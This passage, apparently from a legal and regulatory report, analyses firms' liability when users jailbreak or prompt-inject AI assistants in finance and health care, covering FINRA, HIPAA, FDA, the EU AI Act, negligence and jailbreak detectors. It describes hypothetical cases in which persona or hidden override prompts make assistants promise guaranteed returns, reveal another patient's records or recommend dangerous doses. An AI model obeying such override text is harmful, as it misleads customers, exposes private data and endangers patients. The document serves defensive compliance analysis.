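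Under the directive, "manufacturer" includes a company that presents itself as a product's maker by putting its name on it. A clinic that offers an assistant under its own brand could therefore be liable together with the provider of the underlying model, and the patient could claim the full amount from either. The clinic might object that it provides a service, since the directive doesn't cover services as such.

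A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The European Commission's proposal referred to foreseeable "use and misuse" (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022)), but the final article mentions only use. Under a recital, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behavior of children.

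A teenager who pastes in a famous persona prompt may well fit that description, but an adult who spends hours defeating a clinic's safeguards probably doesn't, even though the clinic could have predicted that someone would try.

A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The recitals mention someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If an attacker's hidden prompt made a clinic's assistant give a patient a dangerous dose, the clinic couldn't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the attacker. But the patient would still have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one successful attack may not be enough to show that.

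A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, so a patient who wrote the jailbreak prompt could lose some or all of the claim.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, though, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A patient would not have to explain how the model works internally. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

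A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless an EU member state has removed this defense. The defense would rarely help with a jailbreak prompt that anyone could have found online. A manufacturer also can't excuse a defect by showing that it arose after the sale if the cause was a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control, so a company that never updates its detector runs a legal risk. The existence of a better detector does not by itself make a product defective. But if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as a separately sold detector's might be, courts have to consider its failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective.

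**Which losses count.** The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Harm from the assistant | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury from a dose that it recommended | Yes |
| Medically recognized damage to psychological health | Yes |
| Loss of a customer's family photos | Yes, though there may be no financial loss if she has a free backup |
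| Loss of records used for work | No |
| Savings lost on a share tip | No |
| Disclosure of private messages | Not by itself |

The directive's exclusion of purely financial loss matters most to banks. All three people in the bank example lost only money, so none of them could claim compensation under it, even if the assistant was plainly defective. A clinic is much more exposed to claims, because bad medical advice can cause physical injury. The clinic's terms of use can't limit or exclude its liability under the directive.

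A bank's customer can still sue in contract or negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules in February 2025, according to Law360. The customer's chances therefore depend on the country, the bank's contract terms and whether she can show the bank was careless.

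## What do regulators require in finance and health care?

A regulated firm can break a rule through its AI assistant even if nobody is harmed and the user provoked the answer. Private claims usually depend on harm, but many regulatory duties concern what a firm communicates, how it supervises its business and what records it keeps. Taking care protects a firm more under some rules than others. For instance, a US broker may not make promissory claims at all, but its supervision only has to be reasonably designed.

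### A guaranteed return from a broker's assistant

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA's rules cover a bank's brokerage arm but not the bank itself. Suppose a customer of a brokerage firm pastes a DAN-style persona prompt into the firm's AI assistant and asks about a fund. In character, the assistant promises a guaranteed return of 12% a year. The customer doesn't invest but posts a screenshot.

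FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* bans any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim in any communication, regardless of harm or what the firm knew. The rule's next sentence, on distributing untrue statements, applies only if the firm "knows or has reason to know" of the problem, so the drafters evidently added a knowledge test where they wanted one. Another paragraph bars predictions of investment performance, with exceptions such as price targets in research reports. The assistant's promise seems to break both bans. In its answers on advertising rules, FINRA confirms that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them.

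The firm could argue that the user dictated the promise and that the rule judges statements in context. This might answer a charge that the promise was misleading, since a person who orders a false promise is not deceived by it. The argument is weaker against the bans on promissory claims and predictions, which apply whether or not the reader believes the claim. A linked disclaimer wouldn't help much either, because FINRA lets firms put additional explanation behind a link, but not to correct a message that is false or promissory on its face. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, the content standards aren't limited to investments, so they could also cover a false promise about something like a fee refund.

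Other duties depend on how many people receive the message. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, and a message to more than 25 is a retail communication. A registered principal (a qualified supervisor) normally has to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, which is impossible for live answers. A single chat reply looks like correspondence, which needs no advance approval. If a jailbreak prompt spread online and 30 customers used it to get the same promise from a firm's chatbot, FINRA might treat the replies as one retail communication, though the rule doesn't address this case.

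### Supervision, advice and records

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with the rules, so one bad answer doesn't prove a breach of Rule 3110. A firm that has sensible written procedures, reviews its chats and corrects problems may comply with that rule even though the promise broke Rule 2210. But a firm with no procedures for reviewing chats breaks Rule 3110 even if its assistant has never given a bad answer.

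The review covers both incoming and outgoing correspondence, so the firm's procedures should also address the jailbreak prompt. A registered principal must conduct the reviews and document them in writing. The firm may send messages without checking each one first, but it then needs staff training, surveillance and follow-up. The *Communications with the Public* section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report criticizes firms for reviewing poor samples, not using targeted keyword searches and ignoring messages in languages other than English. A firm that searches its chats only for English phrases could miss the same persona prompt in Spanish.

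The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest "when making a recommendation" of a securities transaction or an investment strategy (eCFR, *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*). FINRA confirms in its answers that the rule applies when a broker uses AI to make the recommendation.

Whether the assistant made a recommendation depends on its exact words. "Move your savings into this fund today" is a call to act, so it is much more likely to count than "This fund has a guaranteed return of 12%," which is a false statement about a product. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2019, it explained that the rule covers an existing account holder even if she rejects the recommendation. The rule might not cover a visitor without an account who was only trying to embarrass the firm.

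If the rule applies, its care obligation requires the firm to use "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" (SEC, 2022). The firm must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation and have a reasonable basis for making it. A return that the model invented isn't a reasonable basis, but the firm could argue that it took reasonable care to stop the assistant from recommending anything. The SEC's guide to the rule, *Regulation Best Interest*, lists three other obligations: to disclose certain facts, to manage conflicts of interest and to have written compliance policies. A firm that fails to meet any of the four obligations breaks the rule.

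Brokers generally have to keep business communications for at least three years. A firm that deletes a chat containing a bad answer commits a second breach, and a firm whose chat software never stored conversations is in breach even if every answer was correct. For retail communications that no principal approved in advance, the record must also name the person who prepared or distributed them, so a firm has to decide which employee is responsible for text that a model wrote.

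| Duty | What breaks it | Must someone lose money? | Can reasonable care prevent a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2210, content | A promissory claim or a prediction of performance | No | Not on the rule's wording |
| Rule 3110, supervision | Procedures or reviews that are missing or poorly designed | No | Yes |
| Regulation Best Interest, care | A recommendation made without reasonable care or basis | No | Yes |
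| Record-keeping | A missing or incomplete record | No | Not on the rule's wording |

Even where a rule's wording does not allow a company to defend itself by showing that it took care, a regulator can choose not to pursue an isolated answer that a user provoked and nobody relied on. The care the company took and the harm the answer caused also normally affect the size of a penalty.

### What FINRA's guidance on AI adds

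FINRA has no separate rulebook for AI. Its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) states that the existing rules are technology neutral and that the notice creates no new requirements. The rules apply to tools a firm buys as well as those it builds, including AI features in other companies' products. A broker therefore can't pass its duties under Rule 2210 to the model's supplier, although its contract may let it recover some of the cost.

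FINRA's 2025 oversight report described three uses of generative AI at brokerage firms, and the 2026 report added a dozen more, including chatbots, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of the 2026 report, suggests that firms test a model's reliability and accuracy, monitor and log prompts and answers, and record which model version was in use. The report's communications section also tells firms to retain chatbot sessions with investors.

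After a jailbreak, the firm needs the logged prompt to show that the user provoked the answer. It also needs the logged model version to tell whether an update caused the failure and to repeat the test properly.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) wrote in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The FINRA report concentrates on agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. FINRA suggests safeguards including narrow access to the firm's systems, no access to trading or payments, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. An override prompt that makes an agent place a trade raises further problems, because Rule 3110 requires a principal to review all of a firm's securities transactions.

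Most of this advice is optional, and the 2026 report uses phrases like "may want to consider". But Rule 3110 requires supervision to be reasonably designed, and a firm that ignored its regulator's published advice would have more trouble showing that it met this standard.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan separate rules for AI. It relies mainly on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023. The Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also check that customers can understand their communications, and monitor the outcomes customers get.

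The Duty holds a firm to what a prudent firm would reasonably have done for its customers, so the firm isn't responsible for every bad answer. Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm could have expected it, and a bank would struggle to call a well-known override prompt unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that it didn't fail a customer who knowingly spent an evening trying to get a share tip. That argument is weaker for a customer in financial difficulty who copied a prompt from a website because it promised better answers.

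A firm can breach the Duty before anyone is harmed, for example by launching an assistant without considering how it could mislead people or by never checking its answers. The promise of a guaranteed return may also break a separate FCA rule that communications must be fair, clear and not misleading. If the assistant recommends a particular share to a particular customer, it may be giving regulated investment advice, which the firm needs permission to give even if the share does well.

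Customers can't sue a firm simply for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can investigate and fine the firm. FCA rules also make named senior managers accountable for parts of the business, so a firm should be able to say who is responsible for its assistant.

### Another patient's record

Suppose a US hospital's AI assistant answers patients' questions through an online portal and can look up medical records. A user sends an override prompt and asks for another patient's test results, and the assistant provides them.

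The main law here is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which covers most hospitals, clinics and health insurers, as well as vendors that handle patient information for them. Under its Privacy Rule, a hospital may disclose identifiable patient information only for permitted purposes or with the patient's authorization. Neither applies here, so the disclosure is a violation even if the user immediately closes the page. The rule allows some incidental disclosures, such as a name overheard in a waiting room despite reasonable precautions, but an assistant that hands over a record on request hardly fits that exception.

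HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to assess the risks to electronic patient information, reduce them to a reasonable level, control who can access the information, and record and review activity in its systems. The hospital must also protect against threats it can reasonably anticipate. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove a violation, but a hospital that connected an assistant to its records without including it in the risk assessment could be in violation even if nobody attacked the assistant.

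The most important precaution is access control. If the software lets the assistant retrieve only the logged-in patient's record, an override prompt can't make it reveal anyone else's. The hospital doesn't have this protection if the assistant can search the whole database and is restricted only by its system prompt.

The Breach Notification Rule then determines whom the hospital has to tell. It presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that someone compromised the information. The hospital has to consider at least four factors, and in this example they mostly count against it:

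- **The information.** Test results with a name attached are sensitive and easy to identify.
- **The recipient.** The user is a stranger with no professional duty of confidentiality. A doctor at another hospital would be a safer recipient.
- **Whether anyone saw it.** The user asked for the results and read them.
- **What the hospital did afterwards.** It could ask the user to delete the results, but a promise from somebody who has just attacked the system isn't very reassuring.

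Until 2013 the test was whether the disclosure posed a significant risk of harm to the patient. The current test concerns the information instead, so the hospital can't avoid notification by arguing that the patient suffered no embarrassment or financial loss.

The hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within that period, and it must tell the media if more than 500 of them live in one state. It can report smaller breaches to the department once a year. The 60 days start when the hospital learns of the breach or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence, so leaving the chat logs unread doesn't delay the deadline.

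The answer might not be a breach. The model may have generated fictional test results for a fictional patient, which are not patient information, or an output filter may have blocked the answer before the user saw any of it. The hospital needs its logs to establish what happened.

HIPAA's civil penalties rise with the degree of fault, and the lowest tier covers violations that the organization didn't know about and couldn't reasonably have discovered. A careful hospital can still violate the Privacy Rule, but it faces a much smaller penalty than one that willfully neglected its duties. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, though they may have other claims. A consumer health app that HIPAA doesn't cover may instead fall under the Federal Trade Commission's rule on health data breaches.

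### An unsafe dose

If the override prompt makes the assistant recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, the main regulatory question is whether the assistant is a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate. HIPAA is irrelevant if the answer reveals no patient information.

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The main evidence of that intention is the maker's design, instructions and advertising. A hospital chatbot that books appointments and gives directions probably doesn't become a device just because one user tricks it into recommending a dose. If the hospital advertises the chatbot as a way for patients to work out their insulin dose, it probably is a device, whether or not anyone jailbreaks it.

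US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

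The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The third condition rules out an assistant that gives dosing advice directly to patients. A tool for doctors may qualify if it shows the guideline and the patient data behind the dose, but probably not if it gives only a number. The same model can therefore be part of a regulated device in one product and an unregulated tool in another.

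If the assistant is a medical device, its maker has several duties that apply before anyone is hurt. The maker may need FDA authorization to sell it, and selling it without required authorization is a violation even if every dose is correct. For many internet-connected devices, the maker must also have a plan to monitor and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which could well include a known way to override the assistant's instructions.

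The maker must report to the FDA any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Even if a nurse notices the dangerous dose and nobody takes it, the maker may have to file a report, normally within 30 days of learning of the problem. The maker could argue that the software was working normally and the user abused it. But this argument would be difficult to make if the prompt arrived in a document that the assistant had read, because the user did nothing unusual.

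If the assistant is not a device, these FDA duties don't apply. The hospital still has a general duty to provide safe care, and a patient who takes the dose may have a private claim.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems. It requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so one successful jailbreak doesn't automatically show a breach of Article 15.

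The article lists several kinds of attack but doesn't name jailbreak prompts. One kind, inputs designed to make a model err, would plausibly cover an override prompt. Indirect prompt injection fits best, because the attacker is clearly an unauthorized outsider. A customer who types a persona prompt is authorized to use the assistant, so a company might argue that she is not an unauthorized third party. The better reading is probably that she is authorized to ask questions but not to change how the system works. No court is known to have decided the point.

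In finance, the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. In health care, it includes systems for emergency triage and most AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Article 15 normally doesn't cover a banking assistant that explains savings accounts or a clinic's appointment assistant, but it is likely to apply if the bank lets its assistant decide who gets a loan.

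The Act's "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan assistant on a purchased model is normally its provider and has to meet Article 15 itself. If the bank buys a finished assistant instead, it is usually only a deployer, which must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. But a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

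Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to start that August. The current dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that supply general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system, and the European Commission's power to fine suppliers of general-purpose models |
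| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 and related duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, therefore, no bank or hospital can be in breach of Article 15. When the duties start, they will generally cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to test them against attacks and reduce serious risks, but this duty concerns large-scale risks and does not extend to a bank's rule about share tips.

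The maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, that would be €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. Authorities must consider the harm and the company's degree of responsibility when they set a fine, but a company can breach Article 15 without causing harm.

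### Enforcement so far

No regulator is known to have penalized a financial or health care firm because a user jailbroke its assistant, so the interpretations above are based on the wording of the rules and on official guidance.

Most AI cases in these sectors have concerned what companies claimed about their products. Debevoise notes that the SEC and the US Department of Justice have brought charges over "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over such claims. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about how rarely its software, which summarizes patient records for hospitals, made mistakes. A firm that advertises its assistant as impossible to jailbreak would run a similar risk.

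FINRA's 2026 report contains findings closer to the guaranteed-return example. It describes brokers whose mobile apps sent customers false or misleading promotions, some with promissory claims. The findings don't attribute these messages to a chatbot, but they show that FINRA applies its content rules to short automated messages as well as formal advertisements.

A Pennsylvania lawsuit comes closest to being a case about the output itself. In May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, alleging that a character on its chatbot platform told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false license number. The investigator had not jailbroken the chatbot, which was set up to play that character. The state bases its case on the rules about who may practice medicine, so it doesn't have to show that a patient was harmed.

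## Does a detection layer reduce a firm's legal exposure?

A detection layer mainly helps a firm defend against claims that it was careless, because it shows that the firm took a cheap and well-known precaution. It helps less under rules that apply however careful the firm was, such as FINRA's ban on promissory claims, though it still makes a breach less likely. No court is known to have decided whether a business must screen for jailbreak prompts, so lawyers have to argue from older negligence cases, voluntary guidance and a few new state laws.

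### Why a public prompt is harder to excuse

Suppose the bank's assistant reads a web page that contains a hidden override prompt, and then gives an innocent customer ruinous advice. The bank had no detector. The customer's lawyer could argue as follows:

1. The bank should have foreseen the attack, since override prompts have been public since 2022.
2. A cheap precaution was available, because even a small classifier can catch most of the older public prompts.
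3. The precaution would probably have worked. An expert can run the same text through detectors that were on sale at the time and report how many flagged it.

A new attack may be foreseeable too. Courts generally ask whether a business could have expected the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one exploded. The House of Lords held the employer responsible because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

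A claimant usually can't show that any reasonable precaution would have stopped a new attack. If the available detectors catch 30% of a new family of prompts, a detector probably wouldn't have prevented the harm. The age of a prompt therefore matters more for proving that an available detector would have prevented the harm than for proving that the harm was foreseeable.

The bank could reply that no detector catches every jailbreak prompt and that negligence law requires only reasonable care. This is a good defense if the bank's detector missed the prompt, but a weak one if the bank had no detector. The bank could also point out that false alarms hurt customers, such as someone who reports a stolen card and gets a stock refusal. That is a reason to choose the threshold carefully, but it justifies having no detector only if every detector the bank could afford blocks too many customers.

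The bank might add that similar firms don't screen either. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

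The bank's best reply may be that its model already refuses well-known jailbreak prompts. This is plausible for the newest models, but much less so for an old or fine-tuned model that the bank never tested.

### Weighing the cost against the risk

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose with nobody on board, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

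B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A detector prevents only some of the harm, so the right side needs another factor, the detection rate d:

B < d × P × L

The figures in this example are invented, except for the prices per message, which match those of real detectors. A bank's assistant receives a million messages a year, and 1,000 of them contain a known jailbreak prompt. The model gives a forbidden answer to 20 of these, or 2%. One in 20 of those answers causes a loss, and the average loss is $30,000. The expected loss is therefore $30,000 a year, and a detector that catches 90% of the prompts would prevent $27,000 of it.

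The detector costs $20 a year to run and $10,000 in staff time to test and maintain. It also flags 999 harmless messages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each costs the bank and its customer $5 in wasted time. The total burden is $15,015, so leaving out the detector would be careless under the formula. The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Yearly burden | Loss prevented | Careless to omit the detector? |
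|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,015 | $27,000 | Yes |
| Detector costs $0.006 per message | $20,995 | $27,000 | Yes |
| Detection rate of 60% | $15,015 | $18,000 | Yes |
| False-positive rate of 1% | $59,970 | $27,000 | No |
| Model answers 0.2% of the prompts | $15,015 | $2,700 | No |
| Model answers 70% of the prompts | $15,015 | $945,000 | Yes |
| Model answers 70%, false-positive rate of 1% | $59,970 | $945,000 | Yes |

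The share of prompts that the model answers affects the result most, because it varies far more between real systems than the other inputs do. Models from early 2023 answered most of the public prompts, while the newest probably refuse nearly all of them. A bank with an old model and no detector is therefore in the worst position. The false-positive rate has the second-largest effect, and the price of running the detector hardly matters. In the original example, the detector stops being worthwhile once it flags more than about 0.34% of harmless messages.

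American judges rarely do these sums, and they usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula also works badly for injuries, since a clinic would have to put a price on a patient's life. A firm that writes down such a calculation should expect the other side's lawyers to read it.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

A court looking for a benchmark would probably turn to published guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks of generative AI and suggests actions for managing them. It covers prompt injection under information security.

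NIST suggests content filters to prevent harmful, false or illegal output. These can use fixed rules or additional models to flag both inputs and outputs. NIST also suggests regularly checking that the security measures still work, verifying that fine-tuning hasn't weakened the safety controls, and deliberately attacking the system, including with prompt injection. NIST's profile is voluntary and sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate.

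OWASP's guidance is more specific. The 2025 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications puts prompt injection first and recommends seven measures:

- limiting the model's role through its system prompt
- defining the expected format of answers and checking it with ordinary software
- filtering inputs and outputs
- giving the application only the access it needs
- requiring human approval for high-risk actions
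- separating and labeling untrusted content
- testing the system regularly with simulated attacks

OWASP advises treating the model as an untrusted user during testing, which means checking what an attacker could do after taking control of it. That depends on what the assistant has permission to do, which a detector's score doesn't measure.

Both sides could use the OWASP entry in court. A claimant could point out that filtering is on a widely read list of basic measures, and the firm could respond that OWASP doubts whether any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection exists. Neither document is law, so whether a firm followed the advice doesn't settle whether it was negligent. But a firm that has documented its filtering and testing can at least show that it followed advice available at the time, whereas one that bought a detector and never tested it has followed only part of that advice.

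### The defenses in Texas

Texas's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, gives some of this guidance legal effect. The act bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other things. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these bans, although licensing agencies can add sanctions after a court finds a violation. The attorney general must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the firm could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

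The act presumes that a firm used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. It also contains defenses that bear on jailbreaks:

- **Misuse by others.** A firm isn't liable if another person uses its system in a way the act prohibits.
- **Testing.** A firm isn't liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including adversarial testing.
- **Internal review.** A firm isn't liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

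The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents compliance with the NIST profile as a separate safe harbor. The act's wording seems narrower, because the NIST condition is listed among the ways to discover a violation and is attached to internal review. On that reading, a bank would have no defense under this provision unless it found the problem, even if it had followed the profile. It wouldn't need to have followed the profile if it found the problem by adversarial testing.

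A deployer would seldom need the misuse defense, even though it seems designed for jailbreaks. If a fraudster makes the bank's assistant write a scam letter, the bank probably hasn't violated the act, because it didn't intend to encourage crime. The defense is also slightly awkward to apply, since most of the bans cover people who develop or deploy a system, and the fraudster did neither.

The testing defense gives firms a reason to look for failures, but it doesn't expressly require them to fix the ones they find. Still, if a firm finds a prompt that makes its assistant encourage self-harm and leaves the assistant running unchanged, it would be easier for the attorney general to argue that the result was intentional.

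None of these defenses applies to an ordinary negligence claim, because they cover only penalty actions under the act. Texas can also sue under other laws. In October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, alleging deceptive marketing about safety and a failure to protect young users (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). A firm that oversells its detector also risks a deceptive marketing claim.

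### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have given firms similar protection. A risk program in line with NIST's guidance could have helped a firm show reasonable care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

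The new law has no defense for following NIST guidance or for adversarial testing. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* plays down this loss, arguing that firms need such defenses less because the new duties are clearer. That is fair for the law's own duties, which mostly concern notices, records and human review. But clearer duties don't help a firm facing a negligence claim, and the law states twice that complying with it is no defense to breaking any other law.

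Many assistants fall outside the new law. It covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. A chatbot that answers questions is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A bank whose assistant explains savings accounts therefore needs such a policy to qualify for the exemption. Most of the law also doesn't apply to health care organizations that HIPAA covers, except for employment decisions.

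Until the rule expires in 2030, the attorney general must offer firms covered by the law 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In an October 2026 cover letter to draft rules, his department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a statement doesn't bind the department later. A firm that deploys a chatbot also has to check a separate Colorado law on conversational AI services, which the same draft rules implement.

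A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), although on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the date as 1 January. A draft Senate bill would also override state AI laws, including these two, and create a federal duty of care for AI firms, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If a duty of care replaced the state rules, the argument about foreseeable prompts would matter more, depending on which firms the bill covered.

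### Logs as evidence

A log is often the only way a firm can prove it took care. For each flagged message, a useful log records the text, the detector's score and threshold, the versions of the detector and the model, and what the system did next. With these records, the firm can show that a user spent an hour trying to defeat its safeguards, or that the detector was working and the attack was new. In Texas, the attorney general can demand a firm's performance metrics, the known limitations of its system and a description of its safeguards, so a firm there needs test results as well as chat records. Colorado requires firms covered by its new law to keep compliance records for at least three years.

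A claimant can also use the same log to prove that the firm was warned. Suppose one user of a bank's assistant triggers 40 flags in a week, nobody reads them, and the user then gets the assistant to write letters that defraud several pensioners. The bank could have said that it knew nothing about the user if it had kept no log, but the claimant can now show that the bank's own software flagged the user 40 times. Leaving a detector set to record flags without blocking anything is especially risky after the trial period, because the firm collects warnings without stopping any of the prompts.

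The firm can answer that most flags are false alarms when attacks are rare, and that its staff can't read them all. A reasonable firm doesn't have to treat every flag as an attack. But this answer is much weaker when the flags come from one account, because repeated flags are easy to count and a person could review the account in minutes. The firm needs a written rule that its staff can keep, stating which flags they read and how soon. If the rule promises daily review and nobody does it, a claimant could use that as further evidence of carelessness.

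Keeping no logs does not remove a firm's legal exposure. Brokers and hospitals have record-keeping duties, and any firm that expects a lawsuit in the United States must preserve relevant records. If a firm deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable to the firm.

A firm may also worry that improving its detector after an incident will look like an admission. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from using a later improvement, such as adding the missed prompt to the detector, to prove negligence or a defect. The claimant can still use the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that it was possible if the firm denies this.

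### What the contracts cover

A deployer that has to pay a customer will want to recover the money from the model provider or the detector vendor. Standard contracts make this difficult in three ways.

**Warranties.** A warranty is a promise about the product. Software vendors usually promise at most that a service will work substantially as its documentation describes, and they disclaim any promise that it is error-free. Missing a jailbreak prompt breaches such a warranty only if the documentation made a specific claim. A bank could ask the vendor to promise a minimum detection rate on an agreed set of prompts, at an agreed false-positive rate. Without an agreed false-positive rate, the vendor could meet the promise with a detector that flags everything.

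A liability cap limits the total a vendor pays. The versions of OpenAI's business terms published up to 2025 limit its liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim arose. If a bank pays a detector vendor $20,000 a year under a similar clause and a missed attack costs the bank $300,000, it can recover at most $20,000 from the vendor. Large customers sometimes negotiate a higher cap for particular losses, such as data breaches.

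**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that third parties bring. Model providers' best-known indemnities cover copyright and similar claims, not claims over bad financial or medical advice. OpenAI's terms also require the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the customer's own application, such as a bank's assistant.

A deployer that switches off a detector can lose whatever indemnity its model provider offers. OpenAI's indemnity for output excludes cases in which the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's filtering or safety features. Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output, but customers who configure its OpenAI models themselves must first adopt a list of safeguards, including its jailbreak detector. These conditions were written for copyright disputes, but they could influence other cases because they show that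 providers regard such filters as a normal part of using their models.

The contract divides the loss only between the companies that signed it. An injured patient can still sue the clinic for the full amount, and the clinic bears whatever it can't recover under the contract. State law can also void an indemnity. Colorado's new law voids clauses that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination through automated decisions, but it generally doesn't restrict commercial contracts otherwise.

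For most deployers, the useful contract terms are therefore notice before the vendor updates the detector, access to scores and logs, permission to publish test results or share them with a regulator, and help with investigations. These terms won't compensate the deployer for a loss, but they make it easier to show that the deployer was careful.

### Insurance for what remains

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced exclusions that each insurer can choose to add to its general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising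 injury.

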